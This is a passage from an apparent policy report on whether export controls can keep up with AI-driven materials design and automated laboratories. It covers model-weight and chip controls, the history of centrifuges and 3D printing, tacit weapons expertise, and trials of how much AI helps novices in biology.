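Meanwhile, Legion LegalTech, a US company and Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports, and conflicted with the protection for informational materials. But the controls ended a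 week after it filed. US courts generally do not rule on a dispute that is over, unless it is likely to recur or the claimant still has something to gain. No ruling in the case appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the main legal question is still open.

Hoefer thinks a more important choice underlies the legal one. A government could control only models that give an adversary something unavailable elsewhere, or any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence assumed the narrower test. The broader test is easier to administer, and a serious argument for it is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But it could apply to nearly every advanced model. For materials, the narrower test also seems more practical, since requiring a licence for information that any library holds would burden chemists everywhere and delay very few weapons programmes.

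The episode also showed that a government can act much faster alone. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can take years to write an agreed change into national law, while Lutnick's letter took effect on the evening it arrived. But the rule, though aimed at foreigners, also cut off every American customer. A similar order against a materials-design service would probably be easier to carry out, because such services have fewer customers and could check their identities.

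### Controls on weights and on computing power

Model weights are the clearest candidate for an ordinary export control, because they are a file that someone can send. In January 2025, the Biden administration added certain model weights to the US control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry, 4E091, applied to unpublished models trained with a very large amount of computation.

It had little practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and many accounts, including the *Harvard Law Review* essay, describe it as rescinded at that point. But Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, noted in June 2026 that the regulation meant to complete the rescission was still only planned. The entry for model weights was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although his department had promised not to enforce it.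 BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The regulation that removed it dealt with remote access differently. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Computing power above a set threshold counts as significant, and operators must add up the capacity of linked sites. BIS (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. Under an earlier regulation, from January 2026, some chip exports to China also require the recipient to check its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, according to the Federal Register (2026).

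This approach avoids the argument about whether remote use is an export, because the government licenses the chip, a physical object, and sets conditions on who may use it later. The November rule also covers some later changes of use, which an ordinary licence check at the time of sale can easily miss. Governments could in principle do the same for the equipment in a cloud laboratory, but they would first have to control that equipment, since most laboratory robots and furnaces need no licence.

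China has moved towards controlling model weights just as the United States has stopped. In October 2026 the Chinese government set out draft controls on the weights of frontier (the most capable) models in Announcement No. 48, together with an interim registration rule. The draft could change before it takes effect. China's developers publish many of their models, so whether the controls allow publication matters more to them than it would to a company such as Anthropic, which does not publish its weights.

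### Why published weights are mostly out of reach

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its weights. US export controls generally don't cover such models because published information is exempt. Entry 4E091, which BIS has since abandoned, also excluded published weights. Reddie notes that nobody can practically contain the global distribution of weights once they are published. The developer has no central service to switch off and cannot see what people ask the model. A letter like Lutnick's would have no useful effect, because the recipient could not recall the copies.

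Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. A US ban on publishing weights would probably also face a constitutional challenge. CSIS notes that judges in the *Bernstein* cases, which began in the 1990s over encryption software, treated source code as speech protected by the First Amendment. Weights are less readable than source code, so a court might not give them the same protection.

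Some controls still apply to what people do with a model after it is published. If a researcher in Chicago uses an open-weight model to work out a way of making a listed alloy and emails it to a company abroad, the email is still an export of technology because the method, unlike the model, has not been published. The control only works if the researcher knows the law and chooses to follow it, or if investigators later find the email.

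Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The first is the decision to publish a model's weights. Until then the weights are a private file, and a government could require tests for dangerous capabilities or a licence to send the weights abroad. The second is chips, because developers need many to train an advanced model, and users still need some, though fewer, to run one. Chip controls can slow the next generation of models, but they do little about models that people have already downloaded and can run on their own equipment.

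After that, governments have to rely on controls over what the user needs to act on the model's answers. An open-weight model can suggest an alloy, but the user still has to find the metal, a furnace and a way to test the result, or a laboratory willing to do the work.

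## What happens to export controls when an item is made where it is used?

Export controls apply mainly when something crosses a border, so a country that makes an item at home for its own use doesn't need an export licence for it. Foreign suppliers may still need licences to send the country the ingredients, machines or know-how. If it already has all of these, export controls can't restrict production.

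Local production also gives officials fewer chances to catch a programme. Suppose a state needs 1,000 listed components. If it imports them 50 at a time, it must place 20 orders, and each time a supplier may become suspicious or a customs officer may open the crate. If it buys one machine that can make the component, officials have only one sale to stop. Later orders for raw material and spare parts may attract attention, but only if they are unusual.

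### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

Governments faced this problem long before AI. In 1954 the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling gas centrifuges to Brazil, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, helped publish. In 1987 Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium with its own centrifuges. Blocking the sale may have delayed Brazil, but too much else changed in those 33 years to know by how much.

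R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that such refusals had stopped being decisive decades ago. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and its technical demands have stayed the same while most countries' industries have improved. Kemp concluded that nearly all states could by then build one without foreign help or any material that export controls can cover.

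His evidence is mainly historical. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also drew on studies the US and British governments once kept secret. In his view, the technical barrier disappeared gradually during the 1970s and 1980s.

Accounts of the article differ slightly on the number of successes. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, and adds in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that several others could have managed alone. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with only modest technical and human resources. Both figures suggest that success without much help was common.

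An early American estimate, since published by the National Security Archive, supports this. The company Union Carbide sorted countries into three classes by their level of industry and estimated that a centrifuge programme would take about five years in a country such as Sweden, six and a half in one such as Brazil and eight in one such as Egypt. By this estimate, only countries in the least industrial class would have needed help from an advanced country, so a refusal to supply could block only those countries. Many of them have industrialised since.

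Kemp wants governments to spend more effort on the reasons states seek nuclear weapons. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built a bomb, and he thinks most states in that position value good relations with other countries more than a bomb. He does not want to abolish the controls, and he accepts that they hinder the spread of higher-performance centrifuges and of other routes to nuclear weapons.

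### Delay, cost and detection

Kemp and his critics agree on more than his title suggests. Jenkins points out that controls force a state to develop centrifuges by itself and spend time solving problems that an experienced supplier would already have solved. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, a study of countries that sell weapons technology, similarly argues that nonproliferation measures can sometimes slow a programme or make it more expensive and politically damaging. Kemp accepts that there is some delay, so the disagreement is mostly about how much effort the delay is worth.

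The delay may be greatest in badly run programmes. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose institutions could not manage a research programme well, and says that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. The Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* recounts that Iraq obtained large quantities of equipment, materials and technology from Western firms. Importing evidently seemed easier than making everything at home, so there were shipments that export controls could block, although much of the trade got through.

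Foreign purchases also leave evidence. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship diverted to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. It had already been negotiating for months, so the seizure was probably only part of the reason. But if a workshop in Libya had made the parts, governments could not have intercepted them in transit to the country.

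Kemp also stresses that secret centrifuge plants are extremely hard to detect, which makes the loss of purchasing records more serious. The IAEA has a partial remedy in the Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to declare domestic factories that make certain nuclear equipment, even if the factories export nothing. This requirement covers only specified equipment and relies heavily on honest declarations. Burkhard and Faragasso's *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards* (2023) identifies oversight of manufacturing capability as a key overlap between trade controls and safeguards, based on a study of covert purchases of parts for the drones used against Ukraine.

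Kemp's history of centrifuge programmes leaves out any government that never started one because the task looked too hard. It also covers only one fairly old technology and organisations with a state's resources, so it does not show that a small group could do the same. If Kemp is right, though, the barrier around basic centrifuges has mostly gone, and automated laboratories can do little to weaken it further. They would matter more for advanced equipment, where he thinks controls still have some effect and where better materials would be useful.

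### The alarm over 3D printing

3D printing, or additive manufacturing, builds an object in layers from a digital file. It seemed to threaten export controls because a buyer could receive the file by email and make the part at home. King's College London's *Export controls and 3D printing* (2013) treated this as a new form of an old worry, since governments had feared losing military secrets by telegraph as early as the First World War.

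The best-known warning came two years later, when Volpe and Kroenig (2015) argued in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* that 3D printing could make it easier for states to build nuclear weapons and harder for others to detect and stop them. At the article's launch, the Carnegie Endowment warned of a "cascade" of proliferation and urged the United States to lead an international response. Grant Christopher, then at King's College London, asked a narrower question: which machines and materials should governments control next? *Use of 3D Printing to Bypass Nuclear Export Controls* (Christopher, 2016) outlined a follow-up project to assess whether ordinary commercial printers could make parts for centrifuges and other nuclear equipment.

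Amy Nelson, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the nuclear alarm was premature. Nelson (2015), in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*, noted that the special steel used in centrifuges was already controlled, even when ground into powder for a printer. Printed parts also needed extensive finishing by experts, and engineers struggled to give them the same properties as conventionally made parts. Nelson expected printing to affect conventional weapons first. In 2013 the State Department had told a Texas group, Defense Distributed, to take its files for printable handguns offline, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

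Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, raised a different objection in a 2017 paper for the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, a network of research institutes. He argued that 3D printing would mostly complicate the work of a terrorist group that wanted only one weapon, because developing a new manufacturing process to make one or a few units usually adds work. He did find one case where printing might help. According to the PRIF Blog, published by a peace research institute in Frankfurt, nobody in the debate claimed that a printer could make a complete nuclear weapon, or even a complete centrifuge.

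### What has happened since

Nelson's forecast has been the most accurate so far. Printed guns are a problem for police in several countries. In 2020 the US government narrowed its exemption for published information, so people need a licence to post a file online if it is ready to load into a machine that makes a firearm.

Metal printing has also become an ordinary part of arms manufacture. By 2024 manufacturers were using it to make components of aircraft, missiles and propulsion systems, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). These were mostly established companies with their own engineers, which fits a prediction in the SIPRI yearbook for 2018 that printing would reduce the need to transfer controlled goods but was unlikely to remove the need for skill in arms production generally.

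No state is publicly known to have used 3D printing to get around nuclear export controls. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, take the danger seriously but still describe it as something that may happen, ten years after the first warnings. A secret programme would try to hide its methods, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. It is better evidence against a cascade of such programmes, because many at once would be hard to hide.

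### Controls on printers, powders and files

Governments could try to control the printer, the feedstock (the material that goes into it) and the digital build file. *3D Printing and Missile Technology Controls* (Brockmann and Bauer, 2017) examined existing and proposed controls on all three. The supplier groups discussed the subject for years without agreeing on a general entry for metal printers. Nelson blamed the slow start on the technology's many civilian uses, its rapid development, and the groups' greater experience with objects than with information.

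In September 2024, about nine years after Volpe and Kroenig's article, the US government began requiring a licence to export certain metal printers, and parts specially designed for them, to any country. Separate control-list entries cover software for developing, making, operating or maintaining the printers, and technology for developing or making them. The printer entry applies only to machines that meet all of several technical conditions, because BIS was concerned with the precision of the newest equipment. Its stated reasons were about conventional military power, and it did not mention centrifuges.

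A worldwide licence requirement is far less restrictive than a worldwide ban. BIS normally approves applications to export to most other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and exporters need no individual licence for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. BIS normally refuses exports to countries under a US arms embargo or on its national-security list, which include China and Russia, and decides the rest case by case. The rules on software and technology also apply inside the United States to foreigners from the countries BIS normally refuses, except for existing employees who already had access. *Classification Details*, an online copy of the US control list, still showed the printer entry in 2026.

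The European Union followed in November 2025 with a new control list that included items on which the supplier groups could not agree unanimously but which all EU members supported, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists new entries for metal printers and for powders of certain heat-resistant and complex alloys. The EU also added "algorithms" to its definition of technical data, the summary shows, which might help officials who want to treat a design program as controlled technology. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the printer entry, like the rest of the list, covers second-hand machines, but it cannot bring back those that left the EU before the rule existed.

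The most recent change added equipment for additive manufacturing with energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants, to the EU list from 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. Lester (2026) reports in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* that Spain already had such a control on its national list. A machine built to print these materials has few civilian buyers, so this entry should be easier to apply than one for metal printers, which aircraft and medical companies also use.

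### How far the comparison holds

Metal printers and automated laboratories are both general-purpose, so their owners can give them new tasks after the sale. But a printer is one product with a maker, a model number and a measurable precision. An automated laboratory usually combines robots, furnaces and instruments from different suppliers, so there may be no single machine for a control-list entry to describe.

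Governments can more easily control automated equipment that makes only one kind of thing. The EU's 2025 update added peptide synthesizers, which assemble short chains of amino acids. Peptides have many medical uses, but some are toxins. The entry refers to a machine's "system synthesis scale", roughly the amount it can make at a time, which separates production equipment from small research models. A similar limit for other automated laboratories would probably leave most current systems uncontrolled, because they make only grams.

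Feedstock controls look weaker for laboratories than for printers. A printer needs powder of the right alloy and quality, and an unusual order for a listed powder may alert a supplier. A materials laboratory uses small amounts of many ingredients, most of them ordinary, and its software may change the recipe after every experiment, so suppliers would have much less to notice. The exception is fissile material, which neither a printer nor a laboratory can make from other materials.

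The automated laboratory's clearest advantage is in quality testing. Finishing and inspection are usually separate jobs from printing, and Nelson saw them as a serious obstacle. An automated laboratory tests as it goes, so it can improve a material as well as make it. However, a good measurement on a small sample does not prove that a full-sized part will survive in use. Someone still has to make that part, perhaps on a printer or in a conventional workshop, and test it.

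3D printing changed how much skill a factory needs at each stage of production, but it did not remove the need for skilled operators. Automated laboratories are meant to take over some of the judgement that researchers gain through practice, so predictions based on 3D printing may underestimate their effect.

Allison and Herzog worry most about a combination of the two technologies, with AI supplying expertise and printers supplying parts. They compare a programme's ability to hide, P(t), with other governments' ability to detect it, D(t), in a simple model:

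RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The relative advantage index (RAI) starts at −30, because proliferation (P) is set at 20 and detection (D) at 50 to reflect detection's current advantage. The model assumes that tools for proliferation improve along a smooth curve, quickly at first, while detection improves in occasional jumps after a crisis. If AI progresses fast enough, the advantage shifts towards the hidden programme. The model is presented as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. Much of the result follows from the assumed growth rates, for which there is little direct evidence.

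Allison and Herzog also discuss a sceptic, Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into a nuclear programme, as they often did with complex hardware. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is already in wide commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to work with it. The record of 3D printing so far supports Montgomery's view, since printers spread widely without any known effect on nuclear proliferation. An automated laboratory combines AI with complex hardware. Its planning software could spread as fast as any other AI product, but someone still has to buy, connect and maintain the robots, furnaces and instruments.

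## Do AI and automation replace the human expertise that weapons work needs?

Nonproliferation controls mostly rely on skilled people being scarce. The best-known argument that this scarcity matters comes from the social scientists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that nuclear weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice. Libraries preserve the physics, but if weapons designers retired without training successors, their practical knowledge would disappear, and a later programme would have to repeat much of the original work of invention.

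### The evidence from nuclear weapons programmes

MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with designers. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, expected fissile material to be the hard part and the weapon itself to be fairly simple. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, they recount that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

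In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support and took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, but Britain's attempt to copy it also took longer than the original project and led to a significantly different design.

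A more telling case is the second American weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed, as the historian Michael Dennis describes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal. Inexperience was one reason, since they had never built a nuclear weapon, but they had also chosen to try unfamiliar designs and materials.

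When MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers at both laboratories, some simulation programs already contained up to a million lines of code, but the designers insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. Dennis adds that a talented astrophysicist needs about ten years to become a capable weapons designer, and that only about 50 Americans had reached that level even at the height of the Cold War.

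### How far the argument goes

The Soviet delay is weak evidence about skill, because the Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by the war. Its designers might have copied the bomb much sooner if they had already had the plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that producing the plutonium took a massive effort, and nobody can say how much of the four-year delay was due to missing skills.

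Livermore's Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s suggests that design is easier than the history implies. As Nautilus magazine recounts, the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information, and they did. But they were trained physicists, and nobody asked them to build it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the workshop skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people who took short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa's programme did this to some extent.

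Tacit knowledge can also be built into equipment over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a standard machine, and users now need only to be trained on it. Automated laboratories are meant to do the same for a much wider range of work, which makes this the most important objection here.

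Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make early failures more common, raise the cost and delay the result. The need for expertise is therefore similar to export controls, which also mostly delay programmes.

### What specialists expected in 2025

Bajema and Zarka's study, which the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded, drew on a survey of specialists about how much of this delay AI might remove. The survey had about 150 questions, and respondents answered only those in their own field. Between 20 and 42 people answered each core nuclear question, compared with 29 to 53 for biological weapons and 17 to 34 for chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and its allies.

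Respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Most thought that models trained on good data could help simulate nuclear weapons designs, but they expected only small gains from robots and 3D printing in manufacturing. On chemical weapons, they saw value in automated process control but thought the claim that AI could automate most stages of production was overstated. Many of the experts interviewed for the study said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers.

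The study's detailed results suggest that AI is most useful to people with enough training to recognise a bad answer but much still to learn, who are not always the most skilled. For biological weapons, the study predicts large gains for scientists who lack weapons knowledge and for state programmes working on new agents. For chemical weapons, it predicts large gains for people with some background in chemistry. In the nuclear field, it predicts that AI will help newcomer states more than established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs.

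The sample is too small for fine distinctions. When 20 people answer a question, each counts for five percentage points, and a majority can be as few as 11. The published overview gives no percentages and mostly reports what "most" respondents thought. The respondents were also a selected group, and many had professional reasons to value hard-won expertise.

A survey from before the 2026 models can still show which barriers specialists thought important, and why. Some of their reasons remain valid. For example, AI cannot produce plutonium or make a badly run organisation work. Other reasons depend on how good the models are. Bajema and Zarka warned that users without expertise could not tell accurate guidance from plausible mistakes, which matters less as models make fewer mistakes. They also expected their conclusions to change if AI gained capable robots or matched human knowledge in every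 field.

### AI as a substitute for experts

Allison and Herzog thought AI might soon replace some of the skilled people a nuclear programme has traditionally needed. In their worst case, the best models could rival a whole weapons design team within a few years. They argue that no company has a commercial reason to build a bomb-design program, but that AI companies have strong reasons to train general models that are good at mathematics, coding and science. These models would gain some ability in weapons work as a by-product.

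Allison and Herzog disagree with Bajema and Zarka mainly about whether a model's general scientific ability can make up for missing data, which neither study tested. Bajema and Zarka stress that information on weapons work is often secret, scarce or of poor quality, so a model has little to learn from. Allison and Herzog expect a sufficiently capable model to infer some of the missing information and to pass on practical know-how to less experienced people.

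Allison and Herzog's index sets a secret programme's starting ability to hide at 20 and other governments' starting ability to detect it at 50. Their scenarios combine different government responses with three speeds of progress in the technologies that help a programme. At the slowest speed, AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and at the fastest, it helps to improve its own successors.

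To turn the index into a risk, the model assumes that ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret weapons programme, for an average of 0.05 attempts a year in total. A formula converts the index into a chance of detection. The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years, calculated from Allison and Herzog's figures.

| Scenario | Early doubling time of the helpful technologies | Ordinary improvements in detection | Large, early improvements in detection | Ordinary improvements, with more states tempted to try |
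|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should invest in detection early, because it works well against slow or moderate progress. It does little against the fastest progress, so in that case they favour limits on the technologies or efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

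The inputs are assumptions, not measurements, and a few of them largely determine these results. Better detection fails in the fastest scenario because Allison and Herzog set the ability to evade detection to level off at 120, while detection reaches only 82 even after the large investments. The 33% is also close to the model's maximum of about 36% if attempts stay at 0.05 a year.

The conversion formula is just as influential. It gives a government a 98% chance of detecting a programme when detection is ten points ahead, 55% when the two are level, and 12% when detection is ten points behind. A 20-point change in a unitless index therefore covers almost the whole range of outcomes. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that some of the most influential values are based on plausibility rather than precedent.

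The fastest growth rate is based on how quickly some AI capabilities have been doubling. AI has kept improving very quickly since, but a programme's ability to hide may not improve as quickly, because the programme still needs uranium, buildings and staff. The index combines all of this in one number, so it can't show how much human expertise AI has replaced.

### Novices in a laboratory, with and without AI

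A controlled trial can measure uplift, the improvement in what people can do with AI compared with other available help. The most informative public trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology.

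In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. The tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type that laboratories use to deliver genes, and measuring RNA. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that might have blocked answers. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but nobody taught them to use the equipment or told them which materials to choose.

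The main test was whether participants could complete the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference, but with so few successes the trial could also have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner.

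When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate handicap) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded steps, which suggests that AI mainly helped people to start and to get further.

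These results were surprising given the models' test scores. A co-author's post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) notes that earlier in 2025 an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices also gain far more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. It gives the improvement as 4.16 times, which appears to be a ratio of odds.

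A lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of the gap. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, an American research institute, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, including about which materials to use. A novice who follows such advice will fail regardless of manual skill. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

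Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. This suggests that people can learn some of what written instructions leave out by watching someone else do a task. A model might help more than the mostly written advice available in 2025 if it produced or selected the right video at the right moment, or watched the user through a camera and corrected mistakes.

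### Later trials, and work other than biology

By early December 2026, no large laboratory trial using that year's models appears to have been published. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection released in November, describes a smaller study. Novices wrote plans for a hypothetical biological project using either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, and the plans written with Beam scored lower. The comparison helped Reflection judge whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. It does not measure how much the models help novices compared with the internet alone, and it does not test practical skill, because nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is at an early stage of laboratory trials for more capable models.

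All of these trials concern biology. No comparable public trial has asked novices to make explosives or process nuclear material, and such a trial would be hard to run safely. The biology results may not carry over. Living cells are unpredictable in ways that metals and powders are not, so some materials work might be easier to learn. But Active Site's participants could fail as often as they liked, while someone learning to make explosives by trial and error might not survive the first serious mistake.

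Even a large improvement in lab skills would not translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but it allows for everything else an attacker would need.

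The best evidence is that mid-2025 models helped novices make progress but did not clearly help them finish. Newer models plausibly do better, because wrong advice was one of the obstacles and the advice has improved. The size of the difference this makes in a laboratory is unknown.

### Do robots remove the need for skill?

Robots could do the physical work for a novice, which better advice cannot do. Software increasingly handles the instructions to the robots too. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs laboratory equipment from requests in ordinary language, so the user no longer has to run the programs by hand. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests that includes writing instructions for a laboratory robot, found that AI agents matched or exceeded human experts.

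Keeping the equipment working still takes human expertise. *LabVLA* (2026), a study of AI models that control laboratory robots, lists problems that simplified tests leave out, including equipment drifting out of adjustment, varying ingredients, contaminated samples and unexpected failures. In most laboratories, a person still handles the pipette and watches for the colour change. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that expanding AI-driven research may depend on custom-made laboratory robots. Someone has to design, install and adjust those robots.

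Automation therefore seems to move much of the skill from the people who do experiments to the people who build, calibrate and repair the machines. For example, graduate students fix the A-Lab's problems from home. Bajema and Zarka likewise found that automation in biology creates new kinds of tacit knowledge instead of eliminating the need for it.

In an invented example, a laboratory replaces ten technicians with robots and two engineers. With fewer skilled people, it is cheaper to run and easier to hide, but it depends more on each of them, and the work may stop if both engineers leave. An ordinary company could ask the robots' manufacturer for help, but this would be risky for a secret weapons programme, because a visiting engineer might notice what the laboratory was making and the manufacturer might need an export licence to assist.

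A customer who rents time in somebody else's laboratory avoids this problem because the owner's staff keep the robots running. Lack of skill is therefore likely to hinder these customers least, and protection depends mainly on whether the owner checks what they ask for.

How far machines can replace human skill in weapons work also depends on how many customers want them. Manufacturers built standard equipment for copying DNA because thousands of laboratories wanted it. Robots that weigh, mix and heat ordinary chemicals have a similar market, and some of what they do would be useful for making explosives or toxic chemicals. Very few customers need a robot that can machine plutonium, so a new nuclear programme would probably have to develop one itself, along with the skills to run it.

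### Trained specialists

Trained specialists already have many of the practical skills that the novices in Active Site's trial lacked, and they are more likely to notice when a model is wrong. Their gaps are usually in neighbouring fields. A chemist who knows little about metallurgy, for example, could use AI to learn enough to apply it. This is the main reason to think AI could help specialists more than novices, but no public laboratory trial appears to have compared trained specialists with and without AI.

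Tests of AI systems working alone give some idea of what a specialist would still have to contribute. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genetics and asked them to choose the next step. Graders compared each answer with the laboratory's decision. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often helped, which suggests that the agents had the relevant knowledge but failed to see that it applied.

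An experienced researcher could supply that hint, while a novice probably could not. But the scores compare an agent with one laboratory's decision, and another choice might sometimes have been just as good. The test is also weak evidence of how fast the remaining gap will close. In November 2026, OpenAI published a related test, *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw results. The tasks include failed experiments and ambiguous images, which are common in real laboratories but tend to be missing from the charts chosen for scientific papers.

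Working scientists also benefit unevenly from AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory. AI would probably also speed up a weapons programme specialist's reading, calculation and planning more than their work at the bench.

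### States

A state can hire specialists, so AI is less likely to determine whether the state can attempt a weapons programme. AI may reduce the number of people the programme needs and help them work faster. A smaller staff would also give foreign intelligence agencies fewer people to recruit or follow, but they might still detect the programme. South Africa's was fairly small and secret, yet MacKenzie and Spinardi report that American intelligence could monitor it in reasonable detail.

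Bajema and Zarka's interviewees thought that states with strong technical resources would gain the most from AI, because they can build their own models and train them on secret data. A state new to nuclear weapons has more to learn but usually lacks such data. It may also struggle to bring AI developers and weapons scientists together, since they rarely work in the same organisation.

Past weapons programs give some reason to doubt that better information alone would save such a state much time. Pakistan reportedly received bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, and Dennis judges that this had little effect on how quickly Pakistan developed its own bomb. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad but still needed time to learn to use it. Unlike blueprints, an AI system could answer questions when an experiment goes wrong. No public evidence shows how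 much difference that would have made in either country.

Faster training may not save any time for a state that has to make its own fissile material, because staff can train while the enrichment plant is being built. AI would shorten such a programme mainly by helping engineers build the plant and get it working sooner, but how soon they can do this also depends on equipment, construction and uranium supplies.

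## How can an automated design loop screen what it is asked to make?

The owner of a cloud laboratory can use capability screening to detect and stop customers' requests, designs or experiments that would yield a controlled or weapons-relevant capability. Automation makes screening easier in one respect. Software has to record the goal, the candidate material, the recipe and the movements before a robot moves, so the owner can examine each of them. A chemist at a bench may never write some of these down. But Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that screening between digital design and physical execution is still largely voluntary.

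### Where a check can go

| Point in the loop | What the owner can examine | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| User | Identity, employer and past orders | What the user will ask for later |
| Stated goal | The properties wanted and the reason given | Whether the reason is true |
| Proposed candidate | Composition, structure and predicted properties | What the material is for, and whether the predictions are right |
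| Experimental plan | Ingredients, steps and quantities | What will happen to the product |
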